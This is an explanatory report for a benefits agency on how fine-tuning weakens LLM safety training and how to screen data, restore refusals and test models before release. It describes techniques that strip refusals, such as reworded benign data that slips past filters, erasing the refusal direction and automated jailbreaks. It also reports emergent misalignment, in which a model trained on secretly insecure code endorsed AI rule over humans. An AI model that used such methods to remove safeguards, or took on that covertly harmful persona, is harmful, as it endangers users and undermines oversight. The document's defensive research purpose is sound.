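Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could tune only by uploading examples through OpenAI's API. Both models had gone through extensive safety training. They trained each model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The rates below count only the answers that scored 5.

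| Model | Training data | Violation rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's API | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's API | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The commercial model got worse by more points than the open one, so an agency that tunes through a vendor still has this problem. The agency also has fewer ways to limit the damage, since OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes through the data. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concludes that such tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and vendors may protect their tuning services better now. People can also deliberately remove the safeguards from both open and commercial models at little cost.

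### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, and the rest follows from them. Llama-2-7B-Chat started its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the paper's harmful test instructions. The version of the model without safety training complied with 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of its reply and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%.

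If safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, fine-tuning should do its damage there, and restoring a refusal's opening words should recover much of the safety. This would be a problem for a benefits agency that tunes a model on its letters, which all open with a name and go straight to a decision. There is less evidence about how tuning affects opening words than about their importance to safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how tuning changes a model word by word and found the largest changes in the first few words, but they trained on harmful examples. They argue that harmless data have the same effect.

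A second explanation is that fine-tuning may interfere with a model's "refusal direction". Researchers find this direction by averaging the lists of numbers that represent harmful prompts inside the model and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. In earlier work on 13 open models, removing the direction from the model's calculations nearly ended refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes three ways fine-tuning could interfere with it. The lists for harmful prompts can drift away from the direction, the direction can turn, and the updates for the new task can run along it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Asif and Amiri saw all three effects grow along with the violation rate, but they too had trained on harmful examples (ten of them).

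If this account is right, a tuned model stays safe to the extent that it keeps its original refusal direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this by using LoRA to tune models on harmless data for three tasks in turn (writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples each. In some runs they added 500 examples of dangerous and harmless-but-suspicious requests, and either trained the model on well-written replies to them or kept its output on them close to the original model's. The table gives their averages for Mistral-7B on 240 harmful requests.

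| Training | Similarity to the original refusal direction (1 = identical) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 52.1% |
| The three tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Tasks plus written safe replies | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Tasks plus the original model's output | 0.976 | 46.7% |

The direction turned by almost the same amount in the safest model and the least safe one, so similarity to the original seems to measure how much a model has changed and is a poor guide to whether the change made it safer. A model that stays close to its original is only as safe as the original, and Mistral-7B complied with half the harmful requests before fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B, erasing the direction removed 71% of refusals from the model held to its original output but only 6% from the model trained on safe replies. Refusals can evidently depend on something other than this direction.

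The third explanation is that tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this step routing in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra safety training with the same model after full tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers converted the state of each layer into scores for refusing and for answering. The refusal score rose through the middle and late layers in both versions, but the answering score rose earlier and ended higher in the tuned version.

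They then copied the final layer's state from the safe version into the tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost advantage for refusing. This is weak evidence about the cause of the damage, because the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next word. Better evidence is that ten safety examples brought the violation rate back to zero. So few examples should not have been enough if tuning had erased the model's knowledge of what is harmful. Just starting the reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar view by another method, suggesting that safety behaviors are "not erased but shifted" to less influential parts of the model.

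The first and third explanations overlap a good deal, since a routing failure in the last layers would show up in the opening words. The apology experiment fits both. An agency cannot reliably judge safety from either the opening words or the refusal direction, so it has to test what the tuned model actually writes.

### Which examples do the damage

The content of training data is a poor guide to how it will affect a model's safety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on ordinary Alpaca examples and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The models still refused almost everything, averaging 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00 on one standard test. The researchers then reworded harmless instructions so that the untuned model tended to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. A content filter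 flagged none of these examples, but after training on them the three models averaged 2.56, 2.82 and 2.08. Training on openly harmful data produced scores above 4.5.

Their explanation is that each such example teaches the model to replace a refusal with an answer, and the model carries the lesson over to requests that are actually harmful. To test this, they made four versions of the same 100 instructions with identical answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After training, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The harm scores rose with the refusal rates, as the explanation predicts, though each score comes from a single training run.

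What the model learns spreads to harmful requests only if it cannot fit the training data with a narrower rule. In another experiment, the researchers added alarming words to harmless instructions. When the words always appeared together at the end, the model refused 94% of the instructions before training but complied with only 5% of harmful requests afterward, apparently because it had learned to ignore words in that position. When the same words were scattered through the text, it refused 91% of the instructions before training and complied with 69% of harmful requests afterward.

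The share of such examples matters too. When they made up a tenth of a 1,000-example set, the tuned model complied with 11% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when they made up the whole set. Most of the increase came above a share of 70%, which ordinary office data would rarely approach. An agency can still check its training data by running the untuned model on the messages and counting how many it refuses or answers with a warning.

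Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, gave every training example a risk score. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safe ones, and recorded how the weights changed in each. An example's score is high if one training step on it moves the weights toward the harmful copy and away from the safe one. They then ranked the examples in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets by score, drew five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group.

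| Model tuned on 1,000 Dolly examples | Violation rate, riskiest group | Safest group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 0.4% |

All the examples came from the same harmless collection and the training settings stayed the same, so the choice of examples alone accounts for differences of 45 to 75 points. In 10 of 12 such comparisons, the violation rate fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the data correctly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

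Earlier scoring methods tended to mark short answers as risky, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that short answers did not always do more harm. When they left out a correction for the size of each update, they saw the same tendency, and the gap between the riskiest and safest groups shrank from 69 points to 13.

An agency could use such scores to drop its riskiest letters, but it would first have to train a copy of the model on harmful answers, which a security office may object to. *DataShield* (2026) describes a way to rank examples without additional training data, and it also finds that some harmless examples weaken safety much more than others. But even when Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, full tuning on them gave a violation rate of 53%, compared with 76% for a random 100.

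### Settings, size and the choice of model

The agency's training method matters about as much as its training data. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same data.

| Model and violation rate before tuning | Alpaca examples | After full tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 6.2% | 100 | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 6.2% | 5,000 | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 7.3% | 100 | 63.6% | 4.5% |
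| Qwen2.5-7B, 7.3% | 5,000 | 57.9% | 9.1% |

The alarming full-tuning figures come from harsh settings. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. An agency that tested such a model would reject it. With LoRA the scores were 68.2% and 65.3%, so the LoRA results are closer to what an agency would release. LoRA limits how far the weights can move, which was enough to prevent any loss of safety with 100 examples. With 5,000 examples, it no longer protected Llama's safety training but still mostly protected Qwen's.

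The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and the batch size is the number of examples averaged for each step. In the 2023 experiments, a higher learning rate and smaller batches made the damage to safety worse, while extra passes through the data did not always do so. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor choices of such settings explain much of the damage found in earlier studies. They cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, with no loss on the task itself, by carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They counted refusals by looking for keywords, so an answer that apologized and then complied would have counted as safe.

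*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite position and derives limits on how much capability a model can gain without losing safety. In its analysis, the trade-off depends partly on how similar the safety data is to the task data. The two papers can both be right, since a real trade-off can exist and careless settings can still make it several times worse than necessary.

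Damage also builds up unevenly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B through LoRA training on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first the weights moved quickly in the harmful direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, yet the score fell below 1. This pattern would appear if the gap between refusing and answering shrank steadily and then changed sign. With 3,000 Alpaca examples the final score was 3.8, and with 50,000 it was −0.3. An agency can therefore tune a model once with no visible harm, add more data the next year and find that the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

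Repeated rounds have a similar effect. In the experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Llama-3-8B started with a violation rate of 5.8%. After the first of three tasks, the rate was between 10% and 30%, depending on the task. After all three, it was between 20% and 52%, averaging 33.5% over the six possible orders. The science questions did little harm when they came first but a lot when they came last. For the benefits agency, which plans two tuning rounds a year, this is a reason to start each round from the original download rather than last year's tuned version.

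The base model also makes a large difference. After fine-tuning on the same three tasks, Gemma-2-9B went from 2.1% to an average of only 8.5%. Larger models may keep more of their safety training. Training on the riskiest examples gave violation rates of 55% in Qwen's 14-billion-weight model and 29% in its 32-billion-weight model, compared with 71% in the main experiment on the 8-billion-weight model. But the researchers had scored the examples on the smallest model, so they may have been worse at finding the ones that would harm the larger models most.

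### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should rule over humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions chosen to bring this out, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was the same. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over bad code.

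Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, even when the models had as few as half a billion weights. These examples are closer to an agency's work than insecure code is, because agencies also give advice, for example in benefits letters.

Ordinary agency letters seem unlikely to have this effect, because most are correct and written in good faith, whereas the examples in these experiments were consistently bad for the person who asked. But if the benefits agency once ran a debt-recovery scheme that a court later found unlawful, its archive may hold thousands of fluent letters demanding money that people did not owe. Staff should leave those letters out of the training data for legal reasons anyway, and also because they could teach the model a wider habit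 of misleading people.

Training data written by another model carries a separate risk. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model trained on a second model's output can pick up the second model's traits, even when the output looks unrelated to them, provided both started from the same base model. An agency that uses a model to rewrite its old letters in a friendlier style for training should first check how that model behaves.

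### Mild and null results

Studies that use deliberately chosen data or harsh settings make the loss of safety look worse than it often is. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's national communications research institute, tested fine-tuned models that other people had published online. Eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the version Meta had given safety training. But the eight include the original model from before that training, which scored 17.5 points lower, and some that people had made unsafe on purpose. The five that look like ordinary fine-tuning, for purposes such as code, calling software functions or cybersecurity, lost about 1 point on average, and one was safer than Meta's version. The Qwen3-1.7B family showed no average loss of safety.

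These tuned models also lost an average of 9.5 points on general knowledge and reasoning, about twice their loss on safety, so checking only for refusals would miss the larger loss.

A medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave another mild result. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It complied with 18% when the testers changed how it picked its words and dropped the usual chat formatting, and with 31% under an automated attack. Models have weaknesses of this sort before fine-tuning, so tuning probably didn't cause all of them, but a test using only plain requests would have missed them.

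Tuning can also reduce over-refusal. Llama-3-8B originally refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but only 12.3% after tuning on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three tasks. A housing officer who asks about drug dealing in a tenancy would find the tuned model more useful. Part of the damage measured by the violation rate comes from this same general shift toward answering.

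The Llama-3-8B results are the hardest to dismiss because the setup was so ordinary. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless tasks, using 5,000 examples, and one task raised the violation rate to 30% in some runs. Safety Offset Learning found almost no change in similar models after training on 1,000 Alpaca examples, so the amount of training may explain the difference. The benefits agency's 3,000 letters fall between those two amounts.

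None of these measurements comes from the kind of model the agency would choose today, such as Gemma 4 31B. Most come from models of 1 to 9 billion weights released between 2023 and 2025, and nearly all the harmful test requests were in English. Newer models may or may not have sturdier safety training. A reasonable guess for LoRA tuning on a few thousand letters at a moderate learning rate is a loss of between 0 and 20 points, which is too wide a range to skip testing.

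### Terse letters and the benefits agency's model

The standard tests also measure how a model responds to dangerous requests, which matters less to this agency than to most because caseworkers read every draft before a citizen sees it. The agency depends every day on another part of the safety training, the care with which the model answers people in distress, and none of the experiments above measured that.

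Suppose the agency prepares 3,000 old letters for tuning, and 60 of them (2%) reply to people who mentioned suicide or violence at home. One of those replies might say that the payment stopped on March 4 because a form was missing, and that the claimant has 14 days to return it. The caseworker may well have phoned the claimant the same afternoon, but the call is recorded in another system, so the training data includes only the letter. An untuned model would probably have begun by expressing concern and given the number of a crisis line.

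Over three passes through the data, the model trains 180 times on pairs in which a person in danger gets a short note about a form. This is close to what Wang, Hu and colleagues describe, with a warning in place of a refusal. The signs of distress appear in different places in the messages, so the model can't learn to ignore them in one fixed place. These pairs are only 2% of the data, so they probably won't have much effect on the model's refusals of harmful requests in general. But they train the model directly against the response the agency wants for such messages, and the other 2,940 letters add to the effect by rewarding replies that go straight to the decision.

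Archived letters do harm when their content doesn't match what the message needed. Short letters are not a problem in themselves, as the work on risk scores shows. A two-line reply to a question about office hours, for example, teaches the model nothing harmful.

The damage would be hard to see. The agency's 300-message test would contain about six messages of this kind, and a fall from six good drafts to four could be due to chance. In daily use, the agency would receive 400 such messages a day, 2% of its mail. If the tuned model left the crisis line out of a quarter of its replies to them, caseworkers would have to notice the omission in 100 drafts a day that otherwise looked like their usual letters.

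The agency can find most of these letters before it trains. It could have the untuned model draft a reply to all 3,000 messages, then pick out the cases where the model's draft contains a warning or a referral and the caseworker's letter does not. The drafts would cost about $33 at mid-range API prices. Rewriting 60 letters at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours, or $900 of caseworkers' time. The new versions should include what the caseworker said on the phone.

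## Restoring and testing safety before release

Rewriting the 60 letters to people in danger removes the worst examples from the benefits agency's training data. The other 2,940 examples can still weaken the model's refusals, so the agency needs ways to limit the damage and a test that can detect any that remains. A sensible team starts with the training data, because that work is cheap and needs no specialist. It then adjusts the training run, edits the finished weights if necessary, and adds a second model to screen the first one's inputs and outputs.

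### Screening the training examples

A content filter catches only openly harmful examples. Meta's Llama Guard filter missed the reworded instructions described in the last section. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that it flagged every example in a set of harmful requests and answers, and 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca examples.

The untuned model works better as a screen. It refused 34% of the reworded instructions, compared with 2% and 8% in two other harmless-looking sets that did less damage. Counting refusals still misses some risky examples. Among 658 reworded instructions that the model did not refuse, the rewording had made a refusal more likely for 99.7%. An engineer who has the weights can check each letter for this by calculating the probability that the model would reply with a stock refusal.

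The risk scores described in the last section require a copy of the model trained on harmful answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute, a ready-made reward model that rates how safe a reply is, but it separates harmful from harmless data less sharply. Models tuned on the examples it rated riskiest had violation rates 44 points higher on average than models tuned on those it rated safest, compared with 50 points for the researchers' own scores. The reward model was poor at ordering the groups in between, but it is good enough for removing the riskiest tenth of the letters. The fine-tuned model would probably learn the house style just as well from the remaining 2,700 letters as from all 3,000.

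The agency could also change where the training examples come from. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned a small Llama model twice on the same questions, once with answers written by people and once with the model's own answers. Tuning on the model's own answers did far less damage to its safety. The benefits agency could therefore have the untuned model draft replies to old messages and let caseworkers correct the layout, tone and file codes, so that the drafts differ from the model's own writing only where the agency wants a change. Correcting a draft may take no longer than the five minutes needed to clean an old letter.

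### Adding safety examples

Training on letters alone does nothing to protect a model's refusals. Adding examples of safe replies to harmful requests helps protect them, because a change that weakens refusals then makes those replies less probable, which raises the training loss.

The safety gain depends heavily on which safety examples the team adds. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on seven tasks, including medical questions, programming and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They chose the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, first at random and then with their own selection method. The table gives the average violation rates.

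| Model | No safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's violation rate, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to low-quality examples in the dataset. An agency that adds a safety dataset without testing it could therefore end up with a less safe model than if it had left the dataset out. The researchers also used a high learning rate, so a team using a lower one would have less damage to repair and would benefit less from adding safety data.

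Their method selects examples of requests that the model currently handles badly. They average the model's internal numbers over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, then score each reply by how much closer it is to the refusals than to the harmful answers. For each candidate example, they subtract the score of the model's own reply from the score of the reply in the collection, and keep the examples with the largest differences. A simpler version also helped. Pairing a one-sentence refusal with harmful requests that the untuned model had answered protected all three models better than using requests it already refused. A data analyst could run that version without using the model's internal numbers.

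A team can also have the model write its own safety examples. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) prompt the untuned model to write risky questions and then answer them. They remove duplicates and off-topic questions, then revise the answers that a guard model flags as unsafe. The revised cases make up half the safety examples when there are enough of them. When safety examples made up a tenth of the training data, the rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.6% for Llama-3-8B, from 16.4% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.5% to 13.7% for Mistral-7B, averaged over five tasks and three repeats.

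The method did as well as the developer's original safety data on OLMo 2, the only one of the four models whose developer had published that data. BeaverTails again made things worse, raising Llama's rate to 31.6%.

Restoring safety usually reduced task quality only slightly. Zhang and colleagues report changes of about 2 points or less in most cases, and Fang and colleagues usually found losses of less than 1 point. The exception was Mistral, which lost 9 points on a pronoun puzzle and 4 on medical questions. Over-refusal is a bigger worry. In DataRx, over-refusal generally rose as the violation rate fell, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests. The benefits agency should include some alarming but legitimate messages with helpful replies, such as one from a tenant who reports drug dealing next door and asks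 to move.

General safety examples may not protect privacy. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested four models that had learned to behave appropriately in a research setting and then failed on privacy-sensitive requests. Adding safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. *LSSF* (2026) points to evidence that safety examples also have limited effect when harmful examples remain in the training set, so screening the data should come first.

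For 3,000 letters, a tenth would be 300 safety examples. Checking them at three minutes each takes 15 hours, or $900 of caseworkers' time. The examples should include the rewritten letters to people in danger and some requests from landlords or relatives for a claimant's details, with replies that decline to share those details.

### Limiting how far the weights move

LoRA limits the change to the weights, and careful settings, such as a lower learning rate, can limit it further. In DataRx, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold. Accuracy improved on most tasks, but safety got worse for all three models on most tasks. An engineer who looks only at the task score will therefore tend to pick the higher rate, even though it is less safe.

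A stricter approach adds a penalty to the sum that the training program minimizes:

(ρ / 2) × ‖Δθ‖²

Here ‖Δθ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, and ρ is a number the engineer chooses. The program then changes a weight only if doing so makes the letters probable enough to outweigh the penalty. *LSSF* compares its method with Lisa, which is of this general kind, and notes that limiting the changes hinders task performance to some extent.

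Learning a layout, a tone and a set of file codes is a small change for the model, so a tight limit may not hurt the results much. The engineer can train four versions at different learning rates, which the budget for each tuning round already covers. The best choice is the lowest rate that gets the layout and codes right, even if a higher rate scores a point or two better. This takes an engineer who has tuned models before, but no new software. It cannot make up for a base model with poor safety. Mistral-7B complied with 65.5% of the harmful requests on one test before any tuning, and it became considerably less safe even when tuned at the low rate.

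### Restoring the refusal direction

If the finished model still complies with too many harmful requests, an engineer can edit its weights without more training. Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, does this using the original model's refusal direction.

The engineer first runs harmful prompts through the tuned model and records the outputs of a matrix W. From these outputs the engineer finds the few directions in which harmful prompts produce the strongest signal. Call Π the operation that keeps only the part of an output lying along those directions. The method then replaces W with

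W + α r rᵀ Π W

where α is a small number that sets the strength of the correction. If the matrix used to give the output h, it now gives h + βr, with β = α × rᵀΠh. A harmful prompt produces a large Πh, so the output moves toward refusal. A harmless one should produce a small Πh and leave the output almost unchanged.

Chhabra and colleagues tried this on five tuned models published by others. The automated attack in the table uses the model's weights to search for wording that gets past the model's refusals.

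| Tuned model | Automated attack succeeds, before → after | Complies with harmful requests in its own field, before → after | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

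The safety gains on Gemma-2 were large, but the Llama-2 finance model's gain on prompts in its own field was two of 142 prompts. Scores on each model's own subject changed by about 3 points at most. The Gemma finance model, whose safety improved most, lost 5 points on one general reading test.

In a trial on the medical Llama model, an early form of the edit cut the automated attack's success rate from 31% to 4% when it used the original model's refusal direction, but only to 25% when it used the tuned model's own. An agency that might need this repair has to keep a copy of the original model.

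Each model needed its own α and its own number of directions, so the agency has to find an engineer who is comfortable editing a model's matrices and can experiment with these settings. The tested models have 7 and 9 billion weights and date from 2023 and 2024. A newer model may spread its refusals more widely, as the Llama-3 experiments in the last section suggest.

The benefits agency has another reason to do this repair late. A model that refuses more readily could turn away a claimant who mentions suicide, when it should answer with care. The published tests of SPECTRA did not cover such messages.

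### Guard models

A guard model checks each incoming message, each draft, or both, and flags what it classifies as unsafe. The agency doesn't tune the guard on letters, so tuning the drafting model cannot weaken the guard. In a hypothetical case where the drafting model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the guard catches 80% of those answers, answers to 1% of harmful requests get through. A guard may do worse, though, on the requests that the drafting model fails to refuse.

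The systems engineer sets up the guard model, which needs no training. A guard with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory at two bytes per weight and adds a short delay. It doesn't change the quality of the drafts, but it will raise false alarms. If it flagged 0.6% of the agency's mail, as Llama Guard did with ordinary Alpaca examples, it would flag 120 messages a day. Answering those by hand would take caseworkers 20 hours, so showing a warning next to the draft is more practical than blocking it.

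A general guard model checks for dangerous content, so it would not flag a polite letter about a missing form. The agency needs a separate check on incoming mail to identify people in distress. A small model trained to sort messages could mark those that mention suicide, violence or homelessness and send them straight to experienced staff. If it caught 95% of the 400 such messages a day, 20 would still reach the drafting model, which therefore has to handle them properly too.

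### What a vendor runs around its model

Companies that sell access to a model add checks that do not come with downloaded weights. Fraser and colleagues encountered several of these checks when they tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, including a safety evaluation listed in the tuning log. The tuned model was slightly safer than the original, while the open models became much less safe after training on the same kind of data. In 2023, tuning had made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, so OpenAI has probably strengthened the service since then. Fraser and colleagues could not tell whether the protection worked during tuning or when the model answered.

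That uncertainty matters to an agency that has a cloud company tune an open model and then exports the weights, because the export doesn't include any protection provided by the company's filters.

OpenAI was also monitoring the researchers' use of the model, and partway through the tests it emailed them a warning that their account was generating political campaign material, almost certainly because ten of the test questions asked for it. An agency that plans to send hundreds of harmful requests through a vendor's API should tell the vendor first, or it could lose access during the test.

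Anthropic has described a similar mix of measures against election misuse: changes to the prompts on its claude.ai website, audits of how customers use its API, account suspensions in extreme cases, and work with AWS and Google to detect harm by users on their platforms. An in-house team has to supply the equivalents, with a guard model for screening and someone who reads the logs for signs of abuse (covered in a later section). Abuse monitoring matters less while only caseworkers can use the model, but becomes essential if citizens can use it directly.

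Renting a model does not guarantee all of these protections, because a vendor may add some of them to its own chatbot before its API. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that journalists tested companies' models through their APIs, and that two of the companies said the answers lacked election safeguards for that reason.

Anthropic told the outlet that its safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API's controls later. Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to best reflect their work on accurate voter information. An agency that builds on an API should assume it gets the model and perhaps some of the chatbot's filters, and should test the model through the same route its software will use.

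### The release test

The agency should run the same prompts through the untuned and tuned models, using the instructions and settings that caseworkers will use. Without the untuned model's score, staff cannot tell whether a failure comes from the tuning or was already in the downloaded model.

| Measure | Prompts | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Harmful requests from a public test set, translated if necessary | The model gives real help |
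| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound alarming, some from the agency's own mail | The model refuses or lectures |
| Task quality | The agency's 300-message test | A caseworker would not send the draft |
| Privacy | The opening lines of all 3,000 training letters, and 100 messages in which someone else asks about a claimant | The draft reveals a personal detail |
| Distressed citizens | 300 messages that mention suicide, violence or homelessness | The draft ignores the danger, omits the crisis line or leaves the question unanswered |

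Fraser and colleagues measured the violation rate with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories. Some categories, such as self-harm and unqualified legal or financial advice, are close to the agency's work. A judge model can sort the answers, but a person should read every answer it marks as a failure, because some of these answers are harmless. For example, one tuned model complied with a request for insults by writing a vague sentence about the economy.

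A script can run the first privacy test by giving the model the start of each training letter and searching the continuation for any name, address or reference number that appears later in the original. Staff should already have removed these details, so a match means that they missed one and the model memorized it. The second privacy test needs a caseworker. For example, the prompt might contain a claimant's file and a question from the claimant's landlord about whether their payment has gone up. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports privacy failures in models trained on appropriate examples from another field, which is a reason to include such cases.

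The distress messages need a separate test set because the 300-message test contains only about six. Staff can collect 300 from one day's mail, remove the names and keep the messages out of the training data. Grading both models' drafts takes 30 hours, and the untuned model's grades remain valid until the agency changes the base model, the prompts or the settings.

The agency should write down its pass marks before it sees the results. It might require no leaked details, no failures on the distress messages, a violation rate no more than 2 points above the untuned model's, and a clear gain in task quality. The last condition matters because the benefit of tuning is modest. In the earlier example, only 20 of 300 drafts had faults that tuning might fix, so the agency can gain at most about 7 points. If the tuned model gains only 2 points, the agency would do better to release the untuned one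 with good prompts.

A team that keeps adjusting the model until it passes a safety test will gradually fit it to that test. A second set of prompts that nobody uses until the final check guards against this.

### How many prompts are enough

If the tuned model passes all 300 prompts, the agency can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. A model with failure rate p would pass all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same limit.

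If the prompts resemble real mail, a failure rate just under 1% could mean almost 200 bad drafts a day at 20,000 messages. To bring the limit down to 20 a day, the model would have to pass 3,000 prompts without a failure, which would take 150 hours to grade. Testing the dangerous cases separately takes much less grading. If the model passes all 300 distress messages, which take 15 hours to grade, the limit is 1% of the 400 that arrive each day, or four bad drafts. Harmful requests are rarer still. If 20 arrived a day, a 1% violation rate would mean one failure every five days.

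Comparing two models takes more prompts. To detect a rise from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, the number needed for each model is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per model. Reading all 2,280 answers at three minutes each would take 114 hours and cost about $6,800, so a judge model should sort them first.

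Running the same prompts through both models can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the tuned model fails on everything the untuned one failed on, plus some new prompts, about 390 prompts are enough. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, the agency needs the full 1,140. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, near the lower end of that range. A team can reach a larger total by using the rewordings of each instruction in the full benchmark, but three versions of one request provide less information than three different requests.

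A rise from 2% to 20% is much easier to see, and 300 prompts will show it clearly. The experiments in the last section produced many changes of that size, so even a small test is worth running.

### The same recipe gives different scores

Fraser and colleagues also measured how much safety scores change by chance. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, which sets the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. They saved each model after every pass through the data and repeated some runs with the Llama model's own answers, which gave them 150 versions to test.

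In the most extreme case, a Llama model tuned with four passes over the Dolly dataset complied with 73% of the 440 harmful requests under one random seed and 82% under another, with identical data and settings. Even the same tuned model scored differently from one test to the next when the software picked its words with some randomness, and the scores of tuned models varied more than those of the originals.

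The agency should therefore test the exact file it plans to release. If staff lose that file and retrain the model on the same letters, the new file needs its own test. When the engineer compares two learning rates, a gap of a few points between single runs is weak evidence that one is better. Training each version three times is practical because each run takes only a night on the spare server. The best of four versions may also owe part of its score to luck, so the agency should base its release decision on a final test with unseen prompts.

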